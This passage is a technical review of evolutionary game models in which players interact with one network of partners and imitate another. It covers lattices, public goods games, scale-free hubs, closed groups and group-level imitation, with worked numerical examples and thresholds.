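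Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005), in *Phase diagrams for Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, had already found such an optimum on the square lattice. They did not find one on the kagome lattice, which also gives each player four neighbours but arranges them in triangles, and where cooperation does best with no noise.

The two-species model, which also has no overlap, allows a comparison at K = 0.1. Its cooperators survive up to r = 0.0228, slightly above the 0.0211 for the ordinary lattice. However, the 2024 paper compares 0.0228 with an older single-species estimate of 0.0261, which would reverse the order. Individuals in the two-species model also have five partners instead of four. These figures do not establish which arrangement lets cooperators survive at a higher cost, but they suggest that under strong selection, removing all overlap changes that limit far less than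 one would expect from the weak-selection formulas.

### Why spite needs overlap

The lower limit of −0.069 concerns a different behaviour, spite, in which a player harms itself as well as others. When r is negative, cooperating brings the cooperator a small gain as well as helping the partner, so a player who defects gives up that gain and deprives the partner of a larger one.

On the ordinary lattice with r = −0.04, a lone defector among cooperators earns 4 and would earn 4.16 by cooperating. Each of its four partners has three cooperating partners left and earns 3.16. Defecting lowers the defector's own payoff by 0.16, but it lowers each partner's by 1. Those partners are also the players it competes with, so they copy it. In general, a lone defector with k partners earns k and each of those partners earns k(1 − r) − 1, so the defector earns more than they do whenever r is above −1/k.

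Spite cannot spread far, however. Once a partner copies the defector, the two adjacent defectors earn 3 each, less than the 3.16 earned by the cooperators around them. One of the two soon switches back, leaving a single defector, possibly one square from where the first one stood. Lone defectors wander across the lattice in this way. They occasionally multiply, and they merge when they meet. At K = 0.1, a lone defector returns to cooperation only about once in 4,400 of its own updates, so a few can persist for millions of generations. Less noise makes them even harder to remove, and at K = 0.06 they survive down to about r = −0.086.

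On the chessboard with diagonal copying, a white defector at r = −0.04 again earns 4 and reduces its four black partners to 3.16. But it competes with other white players, whom it has not harmed and who earn 4.16. They have no reason to copy it, and it soon copies one of them. The black players' losses don't affect which strategy spreads, because all of them cooperate. Hauert and Szabó found that cooperation takes over completely whenever r is negative.

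Sakamoto and Ueda (2023), in *Pink-noise dynamics in an evolutionary game on a regular graph*, also found coexistence on both sides of zero cost when the networks overlap fully. They average payoffs over the four partners, so their noise values correspond to values of K about four times as large. Their simulations, with 1,024 players and 1,000 updates per player, support the general pattern but cannot locate the thresholds, near which Hauert and Szabó needed lattices of over a million players and more than a million generations. Overlap isn't sufficient for spite either, since Hauert and Szabó report that spite does not persist on the lattice with eight neighbours. They call its persistence an anomaly of the four-neighbour lattice, where two partners never have a partner in common.

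### Survival where weak selection predicts failure

The chessboard uses pairwise comparison and has no overlap between the interaction and imitation networks. Weak selection never favours cooperation under either condition. Cooperators survive on the chessboard partly because selection is strong, and partly because surviving from a mixed start is easier than taking over from a single mutant.

Weak-selection theory includes only the resemblance that copying produces, and when the interaction and imitation networks don't overlap, copying never makes a cooperator's partners resemble it. Strong selection also creates a resemblance between neighbours of different colours. Black cooperators among white cooperators earn far more than other black players nearby, so they spread, while those surrounded by white defectors tend to disappear. The surviving cooperators therefore often have cooperators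 of the other colour around them.

If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear as noise increases, because a large K makes selection weak. At r = 0.005, cooperators survive at intermediate noise and do vanish when K is high. They also vanish as K approaches zero. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, reached a similar conclusion for networks with full overlap. They used the same copying formula on lattices and scale-free networks, and found that the network had less influence when they weakened selection a thousandfold. They concluded that results from strong and weak selection are not comparable.

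Strong selection does not, however, help a lone cooperator among defectors. On the chessboard it can spread only within its own colour, and because the other colour consists entirely of defectors, it and its copies always earn 4r less than the defectors they are compared with. Setting n = 1 in the formula for the end states gives its chance of taking over its colour, which is below the neutral value of 1/M for any positive cost and any level of noise. On a 10 × 10 board with r = 0.035 and K = 0.5, the chance is about one in 3.7 million, compared with one in 50 for a neutral mutant.

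At the same cost and noise, cooperators on a large lattice persist in both colours if the population starts as a mixture, because some black and white cooperators are then already neighbours and can help each other. A lone cooperator cannot produce such a pair, because its copies appear only on its own colour and so can never be its partners.

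## Unequal networks and public goods games

In most of the models so far, people play in pairs and everyone has the same number of links. But many joint efforts involve whole groups, and in many social networks a few people have far more contacts than the rest. Group games usually separate the interaction and imitation networks even when the modeller specifies only one network, and this separation can help cooperation on very unequal networks.

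The usual group game is the public goods game, in which each cooperator contributes c to a common pot and defectors contribute nothing. All members, including defectors, then receive equal shares of the total times a fixed multiplier. If the multiplier is 3 and the group has five members, a contribution of 1 adds 3 to the amount shared, of which 0.6 returns to the contributor. The group gains, but the contributor loses 0.4. This dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is between 1 and the group size.

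In the network model that Wang and Su (2024) describe in *Spatial public goods games on any population structure*, each individual organises one game for a group made up of itself and its neighbours. An individual with k neighbours therefore plays k + 1 games, one that it organises and k that its neighbours organise.

### Groups reach further than copying

On the lake with six farms, Ada's own group consists of Ada, Ben and Finn. She also belongs to Ben's group, which includes Cleo, and to Finn's, which includes Eva. She therefore plays with four people but copies only Ben and Finn. On a large square lattice where everyone has four neighbours, each player shares groups with twelve others and copies four. Wu and Wang's lattice has the reverse, with four partners and twelve role models. Peña and Rochat (2012), in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer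 Games*, pointed out this mismatch between partners and role models, which most studies of public goods games had adopted without comment.

*Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013) emphasises that group games cannot, in general, be reduced to pairwise games. For example, if a group needs three contributors to produce anything, the value of one contribution depends on what the others do. In the plain public goods game, however, each contribution adds the same amount to everyone's share whatever the others do, so the game is equivalent to a donation game in which a cooperator spreads its benefit over all members of its groups, including itself. The interaction network of this donation game has a self-loop for every player, and its links have different weights because some pairs share more groups than others.

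Allen and Nowak's exact condition for networks with self-loops then gives the threshold. On the square lattice, pick one of a player's five groups at random and then a random member of that group. This member is the player itself with probability 1/5, and any given neighbour with probability 2/25. In a large population under weak selection, the death-birth rule favours cooperation if

multiplier × (1/5 + 2/25) > 1,

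which means a multiplier above 25/7, or 3.57. Under pairwise comparison only the first fraction counts, so the multiplier must exceed 5. At that point a contribution pays for itself and no dilemma remains. Wang and Su report the same two thresholds.

The same condition covers the case where players copy everyone they share a group with. The table gives the multiplier needed under the death-birth rule.

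| Four neighbours each | Copying neighbours only | Copying everyone in shared groups |
|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 3.57 | 3.75 |
| Ring, two neighbours on each side | 2.94 | 3.33 |

Matching the two networks makes cooperation slightly harder here because, on average, the additional role models share fewer groups with the player than its neighbours do. Under pairwise comparison, the threshold is 5 in all four cases.

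Triangles also matter in public goods games, although they make no difference to the donation game on symmetric networks. Two neighbours with a common neighbour share an extra group. On a lattice where each player has eight neighbours, the death-birth threshold is 5.79, but it would be 7.36 if no two neighbours of a player were neighbours of each other. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) points out that pair approximation misses this effect because it assumes a network without triangles.

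### Hubs

In a scale-free network, the share of members with k links falls roughly as a power of k. Most members have few links, and a few, called hubs, have very many. Modellers often grow such networks by adding members one at a time, with each newcomer more likely to link to members who already have many links.

Simulations that start with a mixture of strategies often find more cooperation on scale-free networks than on regular ones. Peña and Rochat explain how this happens in public goods games. A hub spreads its strategy easily because it plays many games, can earn a great deal, and has many neighbours who consider copying it. A cooperating hub earns even more once its imitators contribute to its games, while a defecting hub's income falls as its imitators stop contributing, until it copies a cooperating hub. Under weak selection, this process does not reliably help a single cooperator,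 and Inaba and Akiyama note that some studies of fixation probability find that unequal numbers of links hinder cooperation.

On a star, which has one hub and many outer members, the death-birth rule never favours cooperation in the donation game, but Wang and Su show that it does in the public goods game if the multiplier exceeds 4. A vacant outer place always goes to a copy of the hub, so payoffs matter only when the outer members compete for the hub's place. Each outer member belongs to two groups. The hub's group gives all outer members the same share, while the outer member's own group contains only itself and the hub. An outer member that contributes to both groups gives up 2c and gains half the multiplier times c from its own group, so it does better than a defector if the multiplier exceeds 4.

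But at a multiplier above 4, an outer member that contributes gets back more than it puts in, so the star favours cooperation only once there is no dilemma left. In the revised version of *Public goods games on any population structure*, Wang and Su attribute part of the general advantage of public goods games to such returns, which they call self-reciprocity. When many stars are linked through their hubs, however, the death-birth threshold falls to 4/3, well below the multiplier at which a contributor recovers its contribution.

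### Copying everyone in one's groups

Peña and Rochat's main experiment kept the groups fixed and changed only the imitation network. In the standard version, players copied their neighbours on the original network, while in the other they could copy anyone with whom they shared a group. Half the players started as cooperators, and all updated at the same time. Each player compared earnings with one role model and, if the role model had earned more, copied their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings. Each data point is an average over 1,000 runs.

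On rings, matching the networks helped cooperation slightly but consistently. The payoffs at the border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors suggest why. Suppose everyone has two neighbours on each side, the multiplier is 3 and each contribution costs 1. The last cooperator then earns 4, and the next three cooperators behind it earn 6.4, 8.2 and 9.4. The first defector earns 6 and the next earns 3.6.

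If players can copy only two people on each side, the first defector sees just one cooperator who earns more, by 0.4. The last cooperator sees a defector who earns 2 more, so it is five times as likely to switch as the first defector. If players can copy four people on each side, the first defector also sees the well-protected cooperators further back, and is three times as likely to switch as the last cooperator. Wider copying also helped cooperation on Wu and Wang's square lattice, where people played in pairs. The weak-selection thresholds indicate that wider copying hinders cooperation, so its benefit on rings depends on the strength of selection or the update rule.

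On scale-free networks, matching the two networks reduced cooperation so much that the advantage of hubs practically disappeared. This happened whether cooperators made a full contribution to every game or divided one contribution among all their games.

Peña and Rochat trace the loss to the many extra links. A hub's group contains all its neighbours, so these neighbours now copy one another. On a star, the outer members no longer copy only the hub, and defectors among them can spread by earning more than the outer cooperators.

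They also studied two stars with linked centres, in which everybody cooperated except one centre. With the standard imitation network, the defecting centre typically converts its own outer members first. It then loses the contributions it depended on and copies the cooperating centre, and its outer members follow. If everyone can copy any member of their groups, the defecting centre can also convert the outer members of the other star, and converted outer members can spread defection to other outer members. Defection can then take over the whole population.

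Cooperation recovered somewhat when players more often copied people with whom they shared many groups. It recovered further when small shared groups carried more weight than large ones, because hubs then regained part of their influence. With this second weighting, cooperation on the double star could survive if the defecting centre had far fewer links than the cooperating one.

In a scale-free network, some people play more games than others, and some groups have more members than others. Peña and Rochat built random networks in which these two inequalities could vary independently. Players copied members of their own groups, with more weight on small groups. Inequality in the number of games generally increased cooperation. The population usually ended with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, and the hubs' initial strategies largely decided which. Inequality in group size increased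 cooperation at low multipliers but reduced it at higher ones. In that case cooperators and defectors coexisted, with cooperators gathering in the small groups.

These results limit the conclusion that people should copy the partners they play with. In the standard public goods game, players can copy only some of the people with whom they share groups. Such a restriction does not change the death-birth threshold in the donation game on regular networks, but on a scale-free network it can be the main reason cooperation succeeds, because it keeps outer members from learning from one another.

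### Two scale-free networks

Evidence from pairwise games on scale-free networks is less favourable to separation. In *Degree mixing in multilayer networks impedes the evolution of cooperation*, Wang, Wang and Perc (2014) typically placed 10,000 players on two scale-free networks, each with an average of four links per player. Players earned payoffs on one network and copied neighbours on the other, by pairwise comparison with K = 0.1. Each player was equally likely to start as a cooperator or a defector.

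Rewiring one or both networks, without changing anyone's number of links, made them differ. In assortative mixing, players with similar numbers of links tend to connect, so hubs link to other hubs. In disassortative mixing, hubs mostly link to players with few links. The two networks are identical when they have the same amount of mixing. The next table compares each combination with a single scale-free network without mixing, across the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and other dilemmas.

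| Interaction network | Imitation network | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Assortative | Identical | Lower |
| Disassortative | Identical | Mostly lower, but survives slightly harsher dilemmas if mixing is strong |
| Assortative | Disassortative | Lower |
| Disassortative | Assortative | Lower, though the two strategies coexist in slightly more games |
| Mixed either way | Unmixed | Lower |
| Unmixed | Mixed either way | Lower |

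Wang and colleagues explain the third and fourth rows by whom hubs play with and whom they copy. If hubs play with one another but copy players with few links, cooperating hubs may earn high payoffs, but defectors with few links can still convert them. In the opposite arrangement, hubs could reinforce one another's cooperation through copying, but they earn too little from their games to do so. Without mixing, cooperators occupied most of the hubs and formed one or two giant clusters. Mixing broke these into smaller clusters, and broke them up more when the two networks differed.

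This comparison of clusters is the study's best evidence that separation itself harms cooperation. The larger set of results is weaker evidence because every pair of different networks also contains mixing, which usually reduces cooperation even when the networks are identical. The amount of mixing also does not measure overlap. Wang and colleagues do not report how many links the two networks still shared, so their results do not test a formula such as hg/l.

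### Different networks, same partners

Su, Li, Wang and Stanley (2019), in *Spatial reciprocity in the evolution of cooperation*, distinguish two meanings of symmetry between the networks. It can mean that the networks have the same structure, or that people choose the same partners for play and for copying. They studied games on weighted networks, including public goods games. According to Inaba and Akiyama's summary, cooperation benefits when the structures differ but people copy the partners they play with.

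The exact condition for the donation game shows how both can be true. Suppose a farmer has four role models, and copies one of them half the time and each of the other three a sixth of the time. If the farmer also plays games with them in these proportions, the two weighted networks are identical. The return probability p(1,1) is 1/4 + 3/36, or 1/3, so the death-birth threshold in a large symmetric population is 3.

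If the farmer instead plays only with the main role model, the networks differ, but p(1,1) rises to 1/2 and the threshold falls to 2. If the farmer plays only with one of the minor role models, the networks also differ, but the threshold rises to 6. In this example, the threshold is lower when the farmer plays only with the person they copy most often than when the two networks are identical.

### Separate ranges for play and imitation

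In simulations by Inaba and Akiyama, agents play with others within one network distance and imitate others within another. The study was prompted by an ecological argument that cooperation evolves more readily when individuals interact locally but learn globally. Each simulation starts from a regular, random or scale-free network with an average of four links per agent. A two-hop extension links each agent directly to everyone within two steps, and the longest extensions reach 20 hops.

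The population has 1,000 agents, and each run lasts 10,000 generations. The cooperation rate is the share of cooperators in the last 1,000 generations, averaged over 100 trials. The update rule named "imitation" in the study, one of three, is pairwise comparison in this report's terms.

In the public goods games, cooperation survived only when play was limited to one hop, probably because the groups grew quickly with the range of play while the multiplier never exceeded 6. On a square lattice, extending play from one hop to two increases each group from 5 members to 13, so with a multiplier of 5 a contributor gets back only 38 per cent of each contribution.

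When the interaction range was one hop, widening the imitation range at first reduced cooperation, but at still wider ranges cooperation rose again or at least stopped falling. This pattern appeared on all three kinds of network, under both the death-birth rule and pairwise comparison. Inaba and Akiyama present the result as an exception to earlier findings that cooperation declines steadily as the interaction and imitation networks diverge.

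The exception is modest. In two of the main examples, which use a multiplier of 5, copying people six or more hops away leads to a higher cooperation rate than copying people at medium range, but a lower rate than copying only neighbours, who are one hop away.

In a public goods game, players share groups with people two steps away, so the interaction and imitation networks coincide when interaction uses one hop and imitation uses two. The initial fall on scale-free networks is therefore consistent with the loss that Peña and Rochat found when they matched the networks. The two studies' results differ on regular networks, since matching helped slightly on Peña and Rochat's rings. The studies used different update rules, and neither isolates the reason for the difference.

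Weak-selection theory explains why cooperation falls as the imitation range grows, but not why it recovers. On a large square lattice with play at one hop, the death-birth threshold for the multiplier is 3.57 with imitation at one hop, 3.75 at two, 4.29 at three and 4.55 at four, and it approaches 5 as the range grows further. Selection is strong in the examples that show the recovery, because fitness equals the total payoff under the death-birth rule.

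The choice of multiplier may also help explain why cooperation does not disappear at the widest ranges. The average group in these networks has about five members, so with a multiplier of 5, contributors get back roughly what they put in, averaged over the whole population. When anyone can copy anyone, clusters lose their importance and cooperators compete with defectors on nearly equal terms. This would not explain a recovery at lower multipliers, however, and Inaba and Akiyama report that changing the multiplier generally had little effect on the trends.

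### The two-star example

Inaba and Akiyama built a small model to illustrate how wider imitation could help. It consists of two stars, each with one hub and four outer members, and the two hubs are linked. Everyone in the left star starts as a cooperator and everyone in the right star as a defector.

Each agent in turn organises a public goods game with at most three of its direct neighbours. Each contributor puts in 1, and the multiplier is 2. Each agent then looks at one random agent, either one or two hops away depending on the version, and copies that agent if its payoff is higher.

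In the first round, the left hub earns at least 4, because it plays in all four games that its outer members organise. Nobody else can earn more than 2. With imitation at one hop, the right hub can copy the left hub, but the outer members of the right star can copy only their own hub. With imitation at two hops, those outer members can copy the left hub directly.

After about four generations, agents cooperate more in the two-hop version. With one hop, they cooperate with an average probability of 56 per cent, which varies between hubs and outer members and between the two stars. With two hops, these differences gradually disappear, and every agent cooperates with a probability of 62 to 67 per cent. Cooperation falls in the left star, whose outer members no longer copy their own hub, but it rises by more among the outer members of the right star.

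The example shows that access to a distant cooperating hub can outweigh the loss of a nearby one, but it does not reproduce the pattern it is meant to explain. In the full simulations, cooperation first falls as imitation widens from one hop and recovers only later. In the small model, which compares one hop with two, cooperation rises immediately. The small model also starts with all the cooperators around one hub, whereas the full simulations distribute them at random. Inaba and Akiyama offer the mechanism only as an initial hypothesis.

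### An unexplained spike in the prisoner's dilemma

The other exception appears when imitation stays at one hop and play extends further. In some prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation rises sharply when play reaches two hops, then drops at longer ranges. The main examples use b = 1.1 and c = 1. The spike occurs on scale-free networks under the death-birth rule, and on all three kinds of network under pairwise comparison.

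This is an increase over the fully local case, unlike the recovery in the public goods games. It also contradicts the weak-selection formula. On a square lattice, extending play to two hops raises the death-birth threshold from 4 to 12, as extending imitation does. A benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.1 is far below both thresholds.

Inaba and Akiyama state that the mechanism is unknown. A single explanation for both update rules may be hard to find, because δ = 0.01 has nearly opposite effects under the two. Under the death-birth rule, δ multiplies payoffs, so each unit of payoff changes fitness by only 0.01. The published formula for pairwise comparison instead divides the payoff difference by δ, so even a small advantage makes copying almost certain.

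Large hubs also cause a problem under the death-birth rule, because their fitness can be negative, and a negative number cannot serve as a weight in a random draw. Two-hop play can give a hub in a scale-free network hundreds of partners, and a cooperating hub with 200 defecting partners would have a payoff of −200 and a fitness of about −1. The article does not explain how the simulation treats negative fitness, so it is unclear whether this affects the spike.

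## Groups whose members play together and copy outsiders

In the standard public goods game on a network, groups overlap, but villages, crews and firms are often closed. Each person belongs to one group and deals mainly with its other members. If people play only inside their group and copy only outsiders, the interaction and imitation networks share no links, and the rule b/c > hg/l excludes cooperation. Yet Choi, in *Play locally, learn globally* (2008), found that cooperation does best when people play inside their group and learn from the whole population.

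### Four combinations of play and learning

Choi's model is a public goods game in which people tend to adopt strategies that earn more. Play and learning can each be local or global. In the 2002 working paper that preceded the article, Choi defines global play as drawing partners from the whole population, and local play as keeping the same partners from period to period. Role models come from the whole population when learning is global, and from one's game partners when it is local.

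| | Learn from game partners | Learn from anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the same partners | Little cooperation | Most cooperation |
| Draw new partners | Little cooperation | Little cooperation |

Neither local play nor global learning supports much cooperation on its own. According to Choi, combining them leads some groups to have many more cooperators than others, so most cooperators play mainly with other cooperators and benefit from their help.

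Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025), in *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, model the opposite arrangement, in which two large populations play together but each person copies only members of their own population. Players can also stay out of the public goods game and take a fixed payoff. In a single population, the shares of cooperators, defectors and non-participants cycle. With two populations, the shares can settle, unless one population starts with nearly everyone using the same strategy. The overall share of cooperators once the shares settle is the same whatever the starting shares, so restricting imitation steadies cooperation without raising it. Because everyone draws on the same pool of partners, a population with many cooperators gets no more help from them than the other population does.

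### Two villages

An example with two villages shows why the source of role models matters. East and West have ten farmers each. Eight farmers in East and two in West each contribute 1 to their village's fund, which triples the contributions and divides the total equally among all the farmers in that village. Each farmer receives 2.4 in East and 0.6 in West, before subtracting contributions.

| Payoff | East | West | Average over both villages |
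|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 1.4 | −0.4 | 1.04 |
| Defectors | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.96 |

Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators in each village, but cooperators earn slightly more on average, because most of them live in East. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Suppose each farmer looks at one random role model, who may be himself. If the role model earned more, the farmer copies that person with a probability equal to a tenth of the difference in earnings. The next table gives the expected change in the number of cooperators at these payoffs.

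| Role models come from | Change per 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|
| The farmer's own village | −16 |
| The other village | +20 |
| Both villages | +2 |

Inside a village, only defectors are worth copying. Nobody in East copies anyone in West, because everybody in East earns more. Western defectors sometimes copy Eastern cooperators, and Western cooperators sometimes copy Eastern defectors. Copying is more likely when a pair of the second kind meets, but there are only four such possible pairs, compared with 64 of the first kind, so Westerners mostly copy cooperation from East.

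### The Price equation

Biologists use the Price equation to divide evolutionary change into parts. Choi extended it to a trait that people either have or lack, such as being a cooperator, and used it to study the differences within and between groups. For a public goods game with contributions of 1, where everybody can copy everybody in proportion to payoff differences, the change in the overall share of cooperators is proportional to

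(multiplier − 1) × V_between − V_within.

V_between is the variance of the groups' shares of cooperators. V_within is the average of x(1 − x) over the groups, where x is a group's share of cooperators, which is zero if every group is uniform. The first term is positive because a group's average payoff rises with its share of cooperators. The second is negative because a cooperator earns 1 less than a defector in the same group. For the two villages, V_between is 0.09 and V_within is 0.16, so the sum is 2 × 0.09 − 0.16, which equals 0.02.

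The two variances add up to the total variance in the population. Cooperation spreads when F, the fraction of the total that lies between groups, is above 1/multiplier. In the example, F is 0.36 and the threshold is 0.33.

The equation also covers the other three combinations. In two of them, people copy only their groupmates, whether they keep the same groups or form new ones each time. The first term then disappears because nobody compares one group with another, and the share of cooperators falls however different the groups are and however large the multiplier is. In the third, people copy from the whole population but play in new groups of ten each time. The groups then differ only by chance, and a tenth of the variance lies between them. Cooperation therefore spreads only if the multiplier exceeds 10, which is when a contributor's own share of the return exceeds the contribution.

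But the success of cooperators in the two villages is fragile, because copying across the border makes the villages more alike and so reduces F. Once one Eastern cooperator has switched to defection and one Western defector to cooperation, the villages have seven and three cooperators, and F is only 0.16. Cooperators now earn 0.74 on average and defectors 1.26, so defection would spread even if villagers copied only outsiders.

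Global learning therefore supports cooperation only if something keeps groups different. Choi found that cooperation is more robust when learning is not entirely global, because local learning limits how far defectors can exploit the cooperators in their group. The Price equation suggests a possible mechanism. If defectors quickly convert their groupmates, they soon have nobody left to exploit, and their group's payoffs fall too low to attract imitators. Local learning lowers cooperation in the short run, but it also makes each group uniform, which shifts variance from within groups to between them.

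### When people copy the person they just played

Local learning has an especially strong effect in pairs, the smallest closed groups. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Campigotto, 2021) distinguishes the people someone interacts with from their reference group, the people whose payoffs they compare with their own. In the model, members of a very large population meet in pairs, play once, and compare payoffs only with their opponent. A player may then adopt the opponent's strategy if the opponent earned more.

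Bilancini and colleagues call a strategy supreme if it always earns more than an opponent who uses a different strategy. They proved that a supreme strategy takes over the whole population if at least one player uses it at the start. In the donation game, a defector who meets a cooperator earns b, while the cooperator earns −c, so defection is supreme.

The result holds even under assortment, the tendency of similar people to meet each other, which usually helps cooperation. Suppose that with probability a a player meets someone with the same strategy, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If x is the share of cooperators, then x changes in proportion to

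x(1 − x)(ab − c) when people compare themselves with a random member of the population, and

−x(1 − x)(1 − a)(b + c) when they compare themselves with their opponent.

Cooperation spreads in the first case if a exceeds c/b, but declines in the second unless a is 1. In the second case, two cooperators who meet earn b − c each, but neither has a reason to change strategy and nobody else sees their success. Assortment makes meetings between cooperators and defectors rarer, which slows the decline but cannot reverse it.

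With random matching, the dynamics follow a modified replicator equation in which a strategy's growth depends on its average payoff minus its opponents' average payoff, rather than minus the population average. A strategy can therefore succeed by harming its opponents, even if another strategy would always earn more. Copying one's opponent leads to general aggression in the hawk–dove game and to the lowest effort in a game where the less diligent partner determines the output. But it does not always produce worse outcomes than other kinds of imitation. Bilancini and colleagues give an example in which the supreme strategy is also the best one for everybody.

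Bilancini and colleagues proved that when players mostly compare themselves with their opponents, the supreme strategy still takes over if they use another rule rarely enough. If players who compare themselves with an opponent always copy one who earned more, up to half of revisions can follow any other rule without changing the outcome. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and a = 1/2, copying in proportion to payoff differences favours cooperation only if more than 80 per cent of comparisons are with random members of the population.

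Bilancini and colleagues suggest that their result may explain why local interaction helps cooperation under the death-birth rule but not the birth-death rule. In their view, only the birth-death rule makes people compare themselves with their partners. Such comparison can be only part of the explanation, because the birth-death rule also fails to support cooperation on symmetric networks where nobody plays with a direct competitor.

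### Closed groups and connected networks

In the model of Ohtsuki and colleagues, cooperation does best when people copy exactly those they play with, but in closed groups this makes cooperation fail. The results are compatible because a closed group and a connected network can have the same numbers of partners and role models but very different structures.

In a closed village of ten, every farmer plays with the nine others and copies the same nine, so h, g and l are all 9. A large connected network can have the same three values. The exact death-birth condition for symmetric networks requires N × p(1,1) to be above 2, and p(1,1) is 1/9 in both. In the village, N × p(1,1) is 10/9, so no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation. The large network easily meets this requirement, and its threshold for b/c is about 9.

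The two cases differ in where competitors get their help. In the village, a cooperator and a defector have the same partners, apart from each other, so the defector always earns more. On the large network, two candidates for a vacant place have mostly different partners, and the cooperator tends to have more cooperative ones. Each individual on a connected network is effectively at the centre of its own group, so comparing two competitors also compares their groups. In closed groups, such a comparison is possible only when individuals copy outsiders.

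Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *When groups attract*, show the same contrast in public goods games where people copy only members of their own groups. If the whole population forms a single group, selection never favours cooperation. If people belong to several groups, selection can favour cooperation, but the threshold multiplier depends on how they choose a role model. For a large population where everyone belongs to two groups of five, the paper's approximate formulas give the following thresholds.

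| Choice of role model | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|
| A random group, then a member according to payoff | 5 |
| A group according to its average payoff, then a random member | 1.67 |
| A group according to its average payoff, then a member according to payoff | 3.75 |

Under the first rule, members of the same group compete to be copied, and defectors have the advantage until contributors get back at least as much as they put in. Under the second, groups compete, and a cooperator in a successful group is as likely to be copied as a defector in the same group. The role models are the same people under both rules. Wang and colleagues also calculated thresholds for 24 real networks of groups, including co-authors and email contacts, and the second rule had the lowest threshold in every network.

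When people could also copy each other's way of choosing role models, cooperators used the second rule, copying from successful groups, more often than the other two, and defectors used it least. A cooperator who follows this rule is likely to remain a cooperator, so the strategy and the rule spread together.

### Getting cooperation into another group

Closed groups can also be linked by individuals who move between them. In *Evolution of cooperation in deme-structured populations on graphs* (Moawad, Abbara and Bitbol, 2023), each node of the network holds a well-mixed group whose members play the donation game and compete to reproduce. Migrants occasionally carry a strategy along the links, but successful groups do not send out more migrants than others. Migration is so rare that all members of a group have the same strategy by the time the next migrant arrives.

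Under weak selection, a single cooperator takes over a group of N defectors and cooperators with probability

(1/N) × {1 − (w/2)[b + c(N − 1)]}.

For N = 10, b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.01, a single cooperator takes over a group of defectors with probability 0.094, while a single defector takes over a group of cooperators with probability 0.106. Cooperators face the same disadvantage each time a migrant enters a group. If five such groups form a ring, a lone cooperator takes over the whole population with probability 0.015, compared with 0.020 for a neutral mutant. Moawad and colleagues conclude that the network cannot help because cooperation takes place within groups and the network affects only movement between them.

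Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, include a tendency to copy successful outsiders, which that model lacks. Their population has M groups of N people. Everybody plays with all their groupmates, usually copies a groupmate, and occasionally copies somebody from another group. Both kinds of copying follow pairwise comparison, but the strength of the response to payoffs can differ between them. It is s_in for copying within groups and s_out for copying between groups.

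Murase and colleagues derive a general condition for one strategy to be more likely to replace another than the reverse, if copying outsiders is rare and mutation is rarer still. For unconditional cooperators and defectors, it becomes

s_out × (b − c) × (M − 1)/M > s_in × [b + c(N − 1)].

The left side is the advantage of cooperative groups as role models, and the right side is the disadvantage of cooperators inside a group. The bracket on the right also appears in the formula for migration. With many groups of ten, b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation is favored only if people respond more than six times as strongly to outsiders' payoffs as to groupmates'. If they respond equally to both, no benefit is large enough.

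Fast copying inside groups keeps them uniform, which makes cooperative groups attractive to outsiders. But it also hinders the spread of cooperation, because a member of a defecting group who copies one of these cooperators earns less than anyone else in the group and soon returns to defection by copying the others. Murase and colleagues note that the population can therefore remain a mixture of cooperative and defecting groups for a very long time.

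### Groups in which people reciprocate

Cooperators can avoid this problem if they respond to what their partners do. In the main model of Murase and colleagues, people play the donation game with each groupmate over infinitely many rounds and occasionally make mistakes. A strategy determines each move from both players' moves in the previous round, which gives 16 possible strategies. Tit-for-tat repeats the partner's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and otherwise defects.

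Murase and colleagues compared 60 pairs with a single group of 120, with c = 1 and equal responses to groupmates and outsiders.

| Benefit b | Which population cooperates more? |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | The 60 pairs |
| 3 | The single group |
| 6 | Both cooperate almost fully |

At b = 1.5, pairs help tit-for-tat replace unconditional defection. Over many rounds, a tit-for-tat player earns the same as a defecting partner, so it has an even chance of converting the partner. Two tit-for-tat players then earn more than two defectors, and outsiders copy them. A single tit-for-tat player has about a 50 per cent chance of taking over the population of pairs, compared with only 18 per cent in the single group.

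At b = 3, pairs are a disadvantage because they expose win-stay, lose-shift to exploitation by a strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected. When the two strategies meet, the exploiter earns 1.67 per round and the win-stay, lose-shift player earns 0.33, so in a pair that player is likely to copy the exploiter. In a group of 120, win-stay, lose-shift players earn almost 2 because they play mostly with each other. A single exploiter therefore earns less than its groupmates and usually disappears.

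The results also depend on how often new strategies appear through mutation, which the table assumes is far rarer than copying outsiders. With roughly one mutation for every hundred times that somebody copies an outsider, people in pairs cooperate about half the time, whether b is 1.5, 3 or 6. People in a single large group hardly cooperate at b = 1.5 but almost always cooperate at 3 and 6. As in the table, pairs cooperate more than the large group at 1.5 and less at 3, but now they also cooperate less at 6. Dividing a population into groups that copy outsiders therefore doesn't always produce more cooperation than one well-mixed group.

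### Groups that compete with their neighbours

So far, outsiders could come from any other group. If people copy only nearby groups, the advantage of copying outsiders can disappear. Suppose eight villages surround a lake, four with the same composition as East and four with that of West. Everyone copies only outsiders, with the same probabilities as before.

| Arrangement of villages | Outsiders come from | Change in cooperators per 1,000 comparisons |
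|---|---|---|
| Four like East, then four like West | Any other village | +5 |
| Four like East, then four like West | The two adjacent villages | −7 |
| Alternating | The two adjacent villages | +20 |

In the second row, most people compare themselves with a village just like their own, where the highest earners are again defectors. Cooperation spreads only at the two borders between the blocks. The variance between villages is the same in all three rows, but it helps cooperation only if people compare their own village with one that differs from it. Local copying tends to create blocks of similar villages, so the favourable pattern in the third row is unlikely to last.

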